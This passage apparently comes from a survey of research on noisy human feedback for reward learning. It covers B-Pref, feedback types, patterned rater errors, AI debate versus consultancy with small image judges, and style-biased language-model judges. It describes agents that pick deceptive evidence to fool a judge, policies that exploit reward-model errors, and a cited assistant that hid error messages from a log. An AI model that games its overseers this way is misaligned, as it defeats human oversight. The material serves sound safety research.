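B-Pref has four tasks. In two of them a simulated body with two or four legs learns to walk, and in the other two a robot arm learns to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. For the walking tasks, the score is

normalised return = average return after learning from feedback / average return after learning from the true reward

where the return is the total true reward in an episode. A score of 1 means that learning from feedback cost nothing. The arm tasks use the success rate instead. Each result is the average of the middle half of ten training runs, so that a single lucky or disastrous run has little influence.

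Lee and colleagues tested two training methods. PrefPPO, their version of a method that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2017, learns only from the policy's latest behaviour. PEBBLE keeps old behaviour in memory and rescores it whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most tasks, by a wide margin with the robot arm. Both methods learned fairly well from the oracle, skipping and equal raters, but often did badly with the mistaken and random-choice raters.

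Performance falls quickly as the error rate rises. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained PEBBLE on the two-legged walking task with different shares of randomly reversed answers. The average return was 864 with 10% reversed, 563 with 20%, 535 with 30% and 127 with 40%. Results also became less predictable, and at 30% the standard deviation between runs was 281, more than half of the average.

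Reversals on obvious pairs probably cause most of the harm. If the reward model already scores one clip 5 points above another, the usual training loss is about 0.007 when the label agrees and 5.0 when it is reversed, so the reversed label has a large effect on the model. When the scores differ by only 0.1, the losses are 0.64 and 0.74, and the reversal hardly matters.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the random-choice rater seldom errs on obvious pairs and still did damage. A mismatch between the reward model and this rater doesn't explain the damage either, because the reward model in both training methods assumes exactly the formula the rater follows, Bradley-Terry with β = 1 and γ = 1. The more likely cause is the number of questions, between 500 and 2,000 in the walking tasks, which may be too few to average out so much noise.

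More surprisingly, policies trained with the skipping and equal raters did better than policies trained with the oracle on the four-legged walking task, the harder of the two. Skipping and answering "equal" are hardly faults. They are extra answers that a protocol may or may not offer, so the result is evidence about protocols as well as raters. A forced choice between near-equal clips trains the reward model to treat one as better without indicating that the difference is tiny, and an "equal" answer corrects that. The option would help less with real people because, unlike the scripted rater, they don't know both totals exactly and can call a pair equal by mistake.

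B-Pref also varies which questions the rater gets. On the four-legged task, asking about pairs on which the reward model was unsure worked better than asking about random pairs, even though the equal rater then answered "equal" more often. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible worked no better than random choice. Asking more questions early or late in training, while keeping the total fixed, made little difference in most tasks.

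### Six kinds of feedback from one reward

B-Pref varies the rater and keeps pairwise comparison as the basic protocol. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the protocol, generating six kinds of feedback from the same true reward and training a separate reward model on each. Its ten environments are six simulated bodies that run, hop or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks.

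They first trained expert policies on the true reward and saved copies at 20 stages of training, so that recordings of the policies included both clumsy and skilled behaviour. They then cut 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps from these recordings for each environment, and a program turned the clips into feedback.

| Feedback | How the program produces it | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
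| Rating | Divides the range of clip returns into ten equal bands and gives a score from 1 to 10 | To predict the score |
| Comparison | Prefers the clip with the higher return and leaves out pairs that are very close | To score the preferred clip higher |
| Demonstration | Has several experts act from a saved starting point and keeps the best attempt | To score the attempt above random behaviour |
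| Correction | Has the experts replay a clip from its starting point and keeps the result if it is better | To score the new clip above the original |
| Description | Sorts individual moments into 10,000 groups of similar moments and reports each group's average reward | To predict that reward |
| Descriptive preference | Compares the average rewards of two groups | To score the better group higher |

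A description is like saying "being in this position and moving this way is worth 0.7". A descriptive preference only indicates which of two such situations is better. The reward model learns about single moments from these two types of feedback and about stretches of behaviour from the other four.

Metz and colleagues also tried rating clips by how far they fell short of what an expert would have achieved, which fits some findings about human preferences better than the plain return does. In the running and swimming tasks, the two methods gave almost the same ratings. The choice would matter more where rewards are rare, because most short clips would have a return of zero whatever their quality.

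### How the ranking changed with noise

Without noise, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best policies. Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the standard choice in the field, across the environments. There were exceptions to the overall ranking, such as the swimming task, where demonstrations did best. In three environments, some types of feedback produced policies as good as the experts. In the swimming task and one of the running tasks (a four-legged "ant"), the results fell well short of training on the true reward.

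A reward model's agreement with the true reward poorly predicted how well the resulting policy would perform. In the ant task, the learned rewards correlated closely with the true ones, but the policies were weak. In the humanoid task, the correlation was lower, especially for demonstrations, but the policies performed nearly as well as the experts. Comparing protocols only by the accuracy of their reward models could therefore rank them wrongly.

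To add noise, Metz and colleagues drew random disturbances from a bell curve, cut off at the ends of the allowed range. The width of the curve is

σ = s × (range of the quantity disturbed)

where s is a noise level that they set equal for all types of feedback. (They write it as β, but it works the opposite way from the rationality parameter, since a higher value means a worse rater.) They disturbed ratings on the ten-point scale and descriptions within the range of group rewards. For comparisons they disturbed the clips' returns and then chose the preferred clip again, so close pairs changed order most often. For demonstrations they disturbed the recorded positions and actions, and measured the noise against the usual variation in those recordings rather than their full range.

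Descriptions were the most robust to noise. As noise increased, ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. Demonstrations changed less, but their correlation was low to begin with. Noise often affected the policies less than the reward models, though the swimming task was more sensitive than most.

Moderate noise sometimes improved policies, particularly those trained on corrections. In the swimming task, it also improved policies trained on descriptions. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise works like label smoothing, which replaces fully confident labels with slightly uncertain ones. Noise mostly changes the order of similar clips, so the model can't learn much from them and relies on clips that clearly differ. The explanation is plausible but untested. Lee and colleagues had applied label smoothing directly to a walking task with the mistaken rater and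 found only marginal gains, but their experiment tested whether smoothing repairs wrong labels, not whether adding noise to correct labels helps. Metz and colleagues also used only three runs per noise level, so a few lucky runs could account for some of the improvements.

The ranking also depended on the amount of feedback. With fewer items, comparisons kept more of their value than ratings and descriptions did. If anything, this test somewhat favours ratings and descriptions, because the program worked out the rating bands and the groups from the full set of recordings before discarding most of the items.

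A simple average of the reward models for all six feedback types matched the best single type in one running task but did no better than the average single type in another. In earlier trials on a simpler version of the task, every pair of types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone.

### Whether equal noise is a fair comparison

The same noise can affect different kinds of feedback very differently. Suppose that clip returns range from 0 to 100 and that noise with a standard deviation of 10 is added to each return. A typical rating on a ten-point scale then moves by about a point, whichever clip it describes. In a comparison, the noise reverses the order of two clips only 0.2% of the time if their returns differ by 40, but 36% of the time if they differ by 5. Comparisons are therefore almost always correct for pairs with very different returns, where errors would do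 the most harm.

Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate human error, since people also click the wrong button or misunderstand a question. They also call their treatment of demonstrations simplistic. A person who demonstrates a task badly still produces a physically possible movement, but adding noise to a recorded demonstration can produce a sequence of positions that no robot could follow. The added noise may therefore test a fault that no human rater has.

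Descriptions have a larger advantage, unrelated to noise. Each one gives the value of a single kind of moment, while a rating covers up to 50 moments at once without showing which of them earned the score. With 10,000 exact descriptions spread over everything the robot has done, the reward model nearly copies the reward function. A person who could supply such numbers would hardly need to give feedback, because they could write down the reward. Metz and colleagues recognise that descriptions would be difficult to collect in practice.

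The same number of items can also take different amounts of effort under different protocols. Clicking on the better of two clips takes a person seconds, while steering a robot through a demonstration may take minutes and some skill. A fairer test would allow every protocol the same amount of human time and simulate the error rate that people show when using it. Metz and colleagues call for studies with people to measure those rates. Until those studies are done, their results are good evidence against assuming that comparisons are always best, but much weaker evidence for replacing them with descriptions.

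### Mistakes that depend on what the rater sees

In B-Pref the mistaken rater errs equally often on every pair. People are more likely to err on some pairs than others, for instance when two clips look alike or a detail is easy to miss. Li and colleagues modelled this by giving each pair its own probability of a reversed answer. They fixed the overall share of wrong answers at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% and varied where the wrong answers fell:

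- On similar clips, measured either directly from the recorded positions and actions or after a neural network has compressed each clip to a short code.
- On pairs that differ greatly in how forcefully the robot moves its joints.
- On pairs for which the reward model predicts almost the same total, so that rater and learner struggle with the same questions.
- On pairs that combine this uncertainty with similarity or with a difference in force.
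- On pairs for which the reward model already leans towards the wrong answer. This "adversarial" pattern requires knowledge of the true reward.

They tested these patterns mainly on RIME, a method designed to cope with wrong answers. The paper that introduced it, *RIME* (2024), reuses B-Pref's raters. The method compares each answer with the reward model's prediction, trusts answers that roughly agree and reverses some that strongly disagree. This works well when errors fall at random, because many of them contradict a confident prediction. It misses errors on pairs where the model's prediction is uncertain, because those errors don't strongly disagree with it.

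The table gives average returns for policies trained with RIME on three locomotion tasks, over five runs each. The last two columns show the most harmful of the eight patterns.

| Task and share of wrong answers | Errors at random | Worst pattern | Where the errors fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, 10% | 848 | 728 | Uncertain pairs that differ in force |
| Two-legged walking, 30% | 363 | 267 | Uncertain pairs with similar codes |
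| Running, 10% | 652 | 522 | Uncertain pairs that differ in force |
| Running, 30% | 473 | 182 | Uncertain pairs |
| Four-legged walking, 10% | 575 | 326 | Uncertain pairs with similar movements |
| Four-legged walking, 30% | 313 | 85 | Pairs where the model leans the wrong way |

The worst of eight averages would usually fall below the random-error figure by chance, and individual runs varied widely, so the gaps in the table overstate the effect. Li and colleagues also tuned the mix of uncertainty and force separately for each task and error rate. Still, when 10% of answers were wrong, patterned errors gave a lower average than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons on these tasks. That number fell to 11 at 20%, then rose to 18 at 30% and was 16 at 40%.

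Which comparisons the rater gets wrong can matter as much as how many. On the running task with 40% wrong answers, the average return was 309 when the errors were random, 270 when they fell on clips with similar movements, and close to zero when they fell on pairs that were both similar and uncertain. Similar clips usually have similar rewards, so confusing them does little to mislead the policy. The reward model had the most to learn from the uncertain pairs. A protocol that seeks out such pairs, as the better versions of B-Pref do, could therefore lose its advantage if people also find them hard.

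Li and colleagues saw something similar when a small vision-language model judged pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. It was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on pictures that looked alike. The policy trained on its judgments scored −201, far better than the −2,237 scored by a policy trained with the same share of random errors. The advantage disappeared with larger models, which Li and colleagues ran only once. One that was wrong 7% of the time led to a score of −158, compared with −22 for random errors.

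RIME's filter did not reliably help under these conditions. Against three methods that don't try to remove errors, including PEBBLE, RIME came first in only 6% of cases on the running task, but in 37% on two-legged walking and 44% on four-legged walking. Each method would come first in 25% of cases if all four were equally good, so the filter did help on the walking tasks. Testing it only against random errors would have overstated its benefit.

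### Choosing among raters of unequal reliability

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that asking the most reliable rater available can be a mistake, even when errors do so much harm. As in the earlier example of two groups with weak and strong preferences, how often a rater errs gives information about the size of a gap in value, which a perfect rater's answers do not provide. A rater with β = 1 picks the better option about 55% of the time if it is worth 0.2 more and 88% if it is worth 2 more.

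Barnett and colleagues prove that a learner's beliefs converge on the true reward as it asks raters more random questions, provided each rater's β is positive and finite. The proof assumes that the learner knows each rater's β and does not rule out the true reward at the start. It does not extend to a perfect rater, because such a rater would give identical answers under any two rewards that rank every option in the same order.

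They then tested how to choose the rater for each question. In their simulation, the learner estimates how much people value a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. It can put each question to any of 21 raters, whose β values are spaced evenly from 0 to 4. For each question, it calculates which rater's answer would, on average, bring its beliefs closest to the truth, and asks that rater. Over 100 questions, repeated for 100 different sets of true values, this strategy produced more accurate beliefs than always asking the most reliable rater, choosing a rater at random or always using β = 1.

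The best choice of rater changed during learning. At first the learner mostly consulted reliable raters, who could quickly establish which of two restaurants was better. Later it consulted less reliable raters, whose mistakes helped it estimate how much better that restaurant was.

This helps reconcile the result with B-Pref, where the random-choice rater did harm. In the walking tasks, B-Pref's learner had to fit a neural network from at most a few thousand answers, and it probably never reached the stage where it had learned the order and had only the sizes left to learn. Barnett and colleagues' learner had only three numbers to find. They also measured the accuracy of its beliefs, whereas B-Pref measured how well a policy performed.

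Knowing β is also an important advantage, because the same choices imply different gaps in value depending on β. If a rater picks the better option 73% of the time, the gap is 1.0 if β = 1 but only 0.2 if β = 5. A learner with the wrong β for a rater will draw the wrong conclusion from that rater's mistakes, and mixing raters with unknown reliability could make this error worse. The simulation also assumes that all raters want the same thing and that their errors are pure noise.

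### Why scripted errors are not exploitation

A scripted rater's faults are fixed before training begins, and most of them leave the policy little to exploit. The rater reads the true reward from the simulator and then corrupts its answer. The mistaken rater, for example, picks the better clip 90% of the time whatever the policy does. The policy therefore can't earn a better verdict by making bad behaviour look good, in the way the software assistant did in Lang and colleagues' example by hiding error messages from the log.

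Among B-Pref's raters, the short-sighted one comes closest to having that kind of weakness, because a policy could gain by saving its best behaviour for the end of each clip. But the program cuts clips from longer episodes, and the policy doesn't control where they end.

The policy can still exploit mistakes in the learned reward model. In B-Pref, the rater keeps labelling new behaviour during training, so these mistakes can be corrected. Metz and colleagues trained each reward model once and left it fixed, which gave their policies more opportunity to exploit its errors. That might explain why reward models that looked accurate produced weak policies in the ant task, though Metz and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

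Even the adversarial pattern in Li and colleagues' experiments is a fixed rule aimed at RIME's filter, rather than a search for the errors that would most harm the policy. On the two-legged walking task, it did less damage than random errors at every error rate. When 20% of the answers were wrong, the average return was 822 with the adversarial pattern and 633 with random errors. The lowest score in a set of scripted raters is therefore an optimistic estimate of the worst case, because a rater or policy that looked for weaknesses could push it lower. These experiments measure how sensitive a protocol is to errors, but a protocol that tolerates many errors may still fail when a policy learns how to cause them.

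## Exact exploitation of a small judge in an image task

To measure how badly a protocol fails when an AI system looks for the rater's weaknesses, researchers need a judge simple enough, and a task with few enough moves, for a computer to find the system's best strategy by search. They have built such a task with images. The judge is a small neural network that has to identify an image from a few visible spots, and AI agents that see the whole image choose those spots.

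### The 2018 experiment

Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced both this design and debate itself in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted to know how a judge could oversee agents more capable than itself, and they gave the agents extra knowledge as a stand-in for extra ability. The images were handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The judge had learned to recognise a digit from six pixels chosen at random from the pen strokes, and was right 59.4% of the time.

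In the debate, one agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both named their digits at the start, then took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had six. They could not alter the pixels. The agent whose digit the judge scored higher won. A search program chose each move by sampling 10,000 possible continuations. It tried all nine false digits for every image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The honest agent still won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the judge alone was right 48.2% of the time, and the honest agent won on 85.2% of images.

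These results depended on the liar naming a digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest agent's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A fixed claim helps the honest agent because the agent can choose pixels that rule out that one lie. The lies that succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary of the work, suggests the rules caused this, since the agents could reveal only pen strokes and the honest one could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

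Irving and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect an opponent to help. Suppose an agent states how many primes there are below a million, and the judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but cannot count all the primes. The judge asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them is false too, and the opponent points to it. The agent then has to split that half in the same way, and after about 20 steps the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test. More generally, Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect play lets a judge with limited computing time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With one agent and no opponent, such a judge can settle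 only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found.

The digit experiment can't show whether this mechanism was at work, because it compared debate only with random pixels. A single agent with no opponent might also have chosen more informative pixels than random selection would. Later work adopted the design, including a 2019 project by Kovařík that used debate to train an image classifier, according to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). An experiment from August 2026 added the comparison with consultancy.

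### How the 2026 experiment works

The 2026 experiment divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four of them, so there are 58,905 possible selections. It uses handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with ten classes in each set. Each set also has a "whitened" version, in which the classes no longer differ in their average pixel values or in simple correlations between pixels, so the judge has to rely on subtler patterns.

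The judge, a small neural network trained on random selections of four cells, was right between 31% and 67% of the time, depending on the image set. It was much more accurate when a program chose the cells that best supported the answer of a second network, which had seen the whole image. With those cells, the judge came within 2.3 percentage points of the second network's accuracy on every set.

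In consultancy, the agent names a class and reveals four cells. It chooses the class c and the selection m that make J(c | m) as large as possible, where J is the probability that the judge gives to class c after seeing m. In two-turn debate, the agent names a class and reveals two cells, then an opponent reveals two more. In four-turn debate, they alternate single cells. If the opponent only tries to lower the agent's score, the value of naming class c in a two-turn debate is

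value(c) = max over a of [ min over b of J(c | a, b) ]

where a is the agent's pair of cells and b the opponent's. This is minimax search. The agent chooses its cells on the assumption that the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and it names the class with the highest value.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the image is a 4. One unusual selection of cells makes the judge 99% confident in a 9, while the best selection for a 4 makes it 97% confident, so a consultant will name 9. In a debate, the opponent can reveal the part of the digit that a 9 would not have, which cuts the judge's confidence in a 9 to 30%. If the most damaging reply to a claim of 4 leaves the judge 80% confident in a 4, the agent will name 4.

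The experiment measures success by selection accuracy, which is how often the agent names the true class, and judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's own top choice is the true class. Selection accuracy is the better guide to outcome quality, since developers would deploy the agent and use its answers. The game doesn't reward the agent for being right, so the agent names the true class only when that class is the easiest to defend to this judge.

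### Three ways to score a debate

The 2026 experiment tests three rules for the opponent:

- Pure critic. The opponent names no class and tries to minimise the judge's probability for the agent's class.
- Early rival. The opponent names a class immediately after the agent, before either reveals a cell. The agent's payoff is the judge's probability for its own class minus the probability for the opponent's.
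- Late rival. The payoff is the same difference, but the opponent names its class only after all four cells are visible.

Suppose the agent has named 4, and the judge's final probabilities are 0.5 for 4, 0.3 for 9 and 0.2 for 7. Under the pure-critic rule, the agent gets 0.5. Under the early-rival rule, it gets 0.2 if the opponent named 9. Under the late-rival rule, the opponent's best choice is the class that finishes ahead, which here is 4 itself, so the agent gets 0. If 9 had finished ahead with 0.6 against 0.3 for 4, the opponent would have named 9 and the agent would have got −0.3.

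The opponent must name a class so that it has an alternative to defend. An opponent that only criticizes can cast doubt on good answers too, as it did with the third rater in the earlier invented example.

### Quantilizers as a dial

The experiment uses agents of intermediate strength to test how a protocol performs as agents get stronger. These agents are quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the idea, gives the example of an AI system that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

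A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that someone trusts, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks these actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top share q. With q = 1 it simply imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any cost that is never negative,

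expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

If the base distribution leads to a disaster once in 10,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 leads to one at most once in 100. A maximiser has no such limit and may choose the disaster every time. Taylor also proved, as *when to use quantilization* recounts, that quantilizing gives the highest expected value for a given limit on how much more likely any action may become. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to drawing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, but also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

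In the image task, the base distribution is a uniformly random choice of cells. The consultant ranks all 58,905 selections by how strongly each supports its class and draws one at random from the top k. It is at full strength at k = 1 and chooses completely at random at k = 58,905. At k = 589 it draws from the top 1%, so if only six selections make a 4 look like a 9, it shows one of them at most about 1% of the time. In debates, both players draw from their top k moves at every turn.

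The agent picks the class with the highest expected score, given how the cells will be drawn, rather than a random class, which would be wrong 90% of the time. A "zero-strength" agent therefore picks the class to which the judge gives the highest average probability across all possible selections of cells. This works like averaging the predictions of many copies of the judge, each given different cells. The judge could not do this alone, because it never receives the other 32 cells.

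### Results with a frozen judge

In the first set of tests, the judge was trained on random cells and then frozen while the agents exploited it. The search was exhaustive, so the figures are the exact results of best play against that judge. All debates used the pure-critic rule. The table gives selection accuracy in per cent, with four-turn debates in the last column.

| Image set | Zero strength | Consultancy at full strength | Debate at full strength |
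|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Clothing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| Photographs | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

Consultancy lost 3.1 to 22.8 points as the agent went from zero to full strength. Debate stayed close to its starting level, and at full strength the two debate formats were 4.8 to 22.9 points ahead of consultancy. A designer who expects the AI system to find every weakness in a fixed judge should therefore prefer debate on all six image sets.

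But debate hardly improved on the zero-strength agent. Even at its best strength, it led by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets. The opponent prevented most of the damage from exploitation but did not bring the agent much closer to the accuracy possible with the full image, which was 97% on the whitened clothing.

The digit results also show why the 2018 comparison with random pixels was too easy. The frozen judge identified 60.6% of digits from four random cells, while a consultant at full strength named the right digit 90.4% of the time. Most of the improvement over random evidence occurred without an opponent.

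On five of the six sets, judge accuracy rose as the consultant grew stronger and then fell, much as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models. At first the consultant found clearer evidence for the judge, but later it found misleading evidence. Selection accuracy, by contrast, fell almost from the start, so researchers who measured only judge accuracy would have missed the early decline in the agent's answers.

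A stronger opponent made the agent's claims slightly more accurate on nearly every set but made the judge's guesses worse. Half of the cells in a debate come from the opponent, who wants to lower the judge's confidence in the agent's class, and this seriously handicaps the judge when there are only four cells. With each protocol at its best strength, the judge was more accurate under consultancy than under debate on four of the six sets.

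### Results with a trained judge

In the second set of tests, the judge could adapt. At each step, the agents chose their best moves against the current judge, and training then adjusted the judge's weights to give the true class a higher probability on the evidence they chose. The judge could therefore learn to account for an interested party having selected the cells.

Irving and colleagues deliberately kept their judge fixed because training it during the game requires the true answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has them. The 2026 experiment's case for training is that the theory behind debate assumes a judge limited only by its computing power. A frozen judge also has habits learned from random evidence, and an opponent may help merely by countering them. Both arguments are sound. A trained judge is the better test of whether debate works for the reason the theory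 gives, but a frozen judge is closer to a rater whom nobody can correct.

Exhaustive search was too slow when the judge changed at every step, so each protocol was limited to 1,296 judge evaluations per image. The consultant tried 1,296 random selections. In two-turn debate, the agent considered 36 pairs of cells and the opponent considered 36 replies to each. In four-turn debate, each player considered six cells per turn, for a total of 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 evaluations.

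The judge also came in two versions. One received only the cells, as in 2018, and the other also received the class claimed by the agent and by any opponent. The table gives percentages for two-turn debates. When the judge received the claim, its accuracy and the agent's selection accuracy were practically equal, so the last two columns show only selection accuracy.

| Protocol | Digits, claim hidden: judge accuracy | Digits, claim hidden: selection accuracy | Digits, claim shown | Whitened clothing, claim shown |
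|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8 | 95.8 | 94.4 | 75.5 |
| Pure critic | 92.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 75.4 |
| Early rival | 58.4 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 76.2 |
| Late rival | 87.8 | 88.1 | 94.1 | 75.5 |

No version of debate meaningfully beat consultancy. Debate's largest lead in the table is 0.8 points, for the early-rival rule on whitened clothing. In a separate run on photographs, debate led by about one point with the same amount of search, but the experimenters did not consider this difference statistically significant.

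The judge that saw the claim learned mostly to accept it, but still lowered its score when the visible cells contradicted the claim, so lying remained risky for the agent. To check whether the judge used the structure of the debate, the experimenters trained other judges on the same kind of evidence with the cells shuffled to hide who had revealed each one. Shuffling made little difference when the judge saw the claim, but when the claim was hidden, it reduced judge accuracy under the pure-critic rule from 92.3% to 87.0%. Even then, the judge may have used the information about who revealed each cell only to guess which class the agent had named.

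Training the judge improved consultancy at least as much as adding an opponent had with the frozen judge. On whitened clothing, consultancy scored 50.6% with the frozen judge and 75.5% with the trained one. Part of that difference may come from the search, since a consultant that tries 1,296 selections covers only 2.2% of the possibilities and may miss the most deceptive ones. But in a related run on whitened clothing with trained judges, consultancy improved from 73.6% with 324 selections to 76.6% with 1,296. Each judge had trained against an agent of the same strength, so it could learn to expect strong evidence for a true claim and to distrust a claim backed by weaker evidence.

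With trained judges, four-turn debates nearly always did worse than two-turn debates. On whitened clothing, for example, the pure-critic rule gave 65.5% with four turns and 75.4% with two. The experimenters found no clear explanation, but limited search may also explain this result, because a player who considers only six cells at a time will often miss the best one. In the exhaustive tests with the frozen judge, the two formats were almost equal.

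### Two protocols that broke

The 58.4% in the table comes from a fault in the early-rival rule. If the agent has named a class that no rival can beat, the opponent's best move is to name the same class. The payoff is then zero whatever the cells show, so neither player has a reason to choose informative cells. The judge receives effectively random cells, and its accuracy falls slightly below the 60.6% of a judge trained on random cells. The agent still named the right digit 93.8% of the time. When the judge could see the agent's claim, it could copy it, so the problem no longer showed in the judge's accuracy.

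One remedy is to require the agents to give different answers, as the 2018 experiment did by assigning one agent the truth and the other a lie. This is hard to apply to open-ended questions, where two different wordings may amount to the same answer. The 2026 experiment instead used the late-rival rule, under which the opponent can't cancel the payoff in advance, so the agent still needs evidence that puts its class ahead. The rule prevented the collapse, but it did not beat the pure critic when the claim was hidden, and it was about level with the critic on whitened clothing when the claim was shown. Its main expected benefit, a judge less inclined to doubt good answers, has not yet been demonstrated.

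The other failure came from training the judge on the wrong quantity. In this version, the judge gave only the probability that the agent's claim was correct, and the players tried to raise or lower that number. Selection accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance, for ten of the thirteen judges, and the best of the other three reached 20.4%. The judge's training loss still fell steadily, so by that measure training seemed to be going well.

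A likely reason is that a judge can predict accurately in its own game without giving the agent a reason to be honest. If the agent names classes at random, one claim in ten is true. A judge that gives every claim a 10% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated, with an average loss of about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a judge that always gives 50%. But the agent gains nothing by naming the true class, so its claims stay random. The agent score difference, Sudhir and colleagues' measure of the incentive to be honest, would be zero for this judge.

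The judges in the main tests avoided the problem by dividing their probability among all ten classes. Giving more to one class meant giving less to the others, and training rewarded them for putting probability on the true class. It is unclear how to do the same when the possible answers don't fit on a short list. The method is already awkward for a contest problem whose answer can be any of a thousand integers, and more so for a free-form question.

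### What the opponent contributes

The 2026 experiment's designers conclude that the opponent acts mainly as a regulariser, keeping the agent away from rare selections of cells that happen to fool the judge. Random choice also avoids these selections, which would explain why debate hardly beats the zero-strength agent. The opponent would stop helping once the judge is trained because a trained judge is harder to fool. On this view, the experiment shows no sign of the mechanism in the prime-counting example, where an opponent lets the judge settle questions it otherwise couldn't.

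The evidence fits this account well, but protection against rare deceptive evidence is still valuable. OpenAI warned in its 2018 summary that debate was not designed to deal with adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a network err. The frozen-judge results suggest that debate can help with a similar problem. Developers can instruct human raters and give them practice, but they can't correct raters' mistakes on questions that nobody can answer, and those raters will keep some of their blind spots.

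Random evidence is also an unusually strong alternative in this task. Even a judge that sees four cells at a time usually favours the true class when its judgments are averaged over many random selections. Four random lines from a book would rarely help answer a question about its plot, and averaging many such guesses might only reinforce a shared mistake. In a task like that, limiting the agent's strength would give up most of its usefulness, and an opponent might help more. The experiment can't test this, because random cells were informative on all six image sets.

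The judges were tiny networks, and better ones might learn to use an opponent's evidence in ways these could not. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that, with language models, debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

The agents also could not explain anything. A cell only supplies a fact, so the judge could not benefit from reasoning it was unable to do itself, as it could with an argument. The 2026 experiment tried a minimal substitute by letting the agents attach a one-bit signal with no fixed meaning to each cell. Judge accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +0.3 points. The judges responded to the signals, but the agents mostly used them to repeat the class they had already named.

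## Language models standing in for human raters

A language model is a closer stand-in for a human rater than the judge in the image task because it can follow an argument. Researchers have asked language models to score answers, choose between answers and judge debates. They mostly use questions with known answers so they can count the mistakes. The studies in this section change the protocol, or make a bad answer more attractive, and record how the verdicts change. None of them trains a policy on the verdicts.

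### Ratings and rankings of the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and comparisons lead to the same preferences. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B, on a scale from 1 to 7. Separately, it compared the same answers in pairs, choosing the better one or calling them equal. They turned the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beats one rated 4. The two formats gave different results for 58% of about 42,000 pairs. With human raters and 500 pairs, the figure was 59%.

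Most of these disagreements arose because a pair was equal under one format but not the other. GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or a 6, so 57% of its pairs tied on ratings. Reversals, where the two formats produced opposite winners, made up 8.9% of all pairs for the model and 14.2% for people. When both formats produced a winner, the winners still differed 38% of the time for the model and 34% for people, compared with 50% by chance. Ordinary inconsistency probably explains part of this, because people also disagree within a single format. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with those of three others and found only 62.7% agreement, even with half credit when just one side said "equal".

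The evaluation format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. The 5.9-point lead for comparisons had disappeared, though the 0.7-point lead for ratings is too small to mean much. An experimenter who measures outcome quality in the same format as the training feedback may therefore favour the protocol that uses that format.

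### How style changes the verdict

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models acting as judges are easier to mislead when they compare two answers or when they score each one separately. They took pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, and recorded which answer a judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, but was told to keep the facts unchanged, and the judge decided again. The judges were four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On average, the rewriting reversed about 35% of preferences from comparisons but only 9% of those from scores. The size of the judge and the kind of rewriting made little difference.

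Some of the reversals may have been reasonable, because MT-Bench questions are open-ended and a more courteous or expert-sounding answer may be better. Tripathi and colleagues therefore built a second test with an objective standard. Each of its 400 prompts came with three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. The researchers told the judge to consider only those instructions. When both answers followed all three, their scores were identical in 85% to 93% of cases, but the judge called the pair a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

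In the same test, the researchers made some of the faulty answers more assertive and left the correct ones unchanged. The two largest judges then did much worse at comparisons, particularly when the faulty answer broke only one or two of the instructions. Their accuracy at identifying the correct answer by scoring stayed about the same. The frequent ties in scoring were therefore not only due to scores being too coarse to register a real fault.

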